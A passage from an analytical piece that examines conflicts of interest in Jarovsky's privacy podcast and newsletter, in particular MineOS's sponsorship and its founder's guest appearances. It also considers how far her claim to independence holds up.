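The podcast also had at least one sponsor. In the notes to the episode on dark patterns, which Chartable dates to 8 February 2024, Jarovsky thanks MineOS, "this episode's sponsor". MineOS is Gal Ringel's company, called Mine in the podcast's earlier notes. Ringel had been a guest in April 2023 and again on 9 January 2024. The notes to the January episode present him, with a lawyer and a privacy specialist from Google, as one of "three leading privacy experts".

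Ringel first appeared almost ten months before the only sponsorship on record, so the dates don't show that MineOS paid for his place on the panel. Jarovsky may have approached the company because she already knew him. The guests on the sponsored episode were two academics from outside the company, Cristiana Santos and Woodrow Hartzog, and the subject came from Jarovsky's own research.

The January episode is the more awkward of the two because it covered how businesses should prepare for the year's privacy problems, and MineOS sold software for that kind of work. The episode's notes mention no commercial connection. It is unknown when the parties agreed on the sponsorship, but if they were already discussing it, listeners had good reason to want to know. Jarovsky did disclose the sponsorship in the sponsored episode, and the notes to the two remaining episodes name no sponsor.

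MineOS' money is therefore weak evidence of any influence on what Jarovsky published. But it makes the word "independent" in the description Piwik PRO printed in 2023 less straightforward, especially since she was also offering sponsors access to the newsletter's readers by January 2024. A publication can accept sponsors and remain independent of them, but readers need to know who is paying and for what.

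Her company gave her a larger and more lasting stake in the subject than one sponsored episode did. She has argued for more regulation while selling the training that new rules make necessary, although she was concerned about manipulation before the company existed. Paid subscriptions may reduce her need for sponsors, but many of those subscribers probably work in the same field as her students. She discloses her connection to the company in the opening lines of the newsletter's "about" text, which introduce her as the academy's co-founder.
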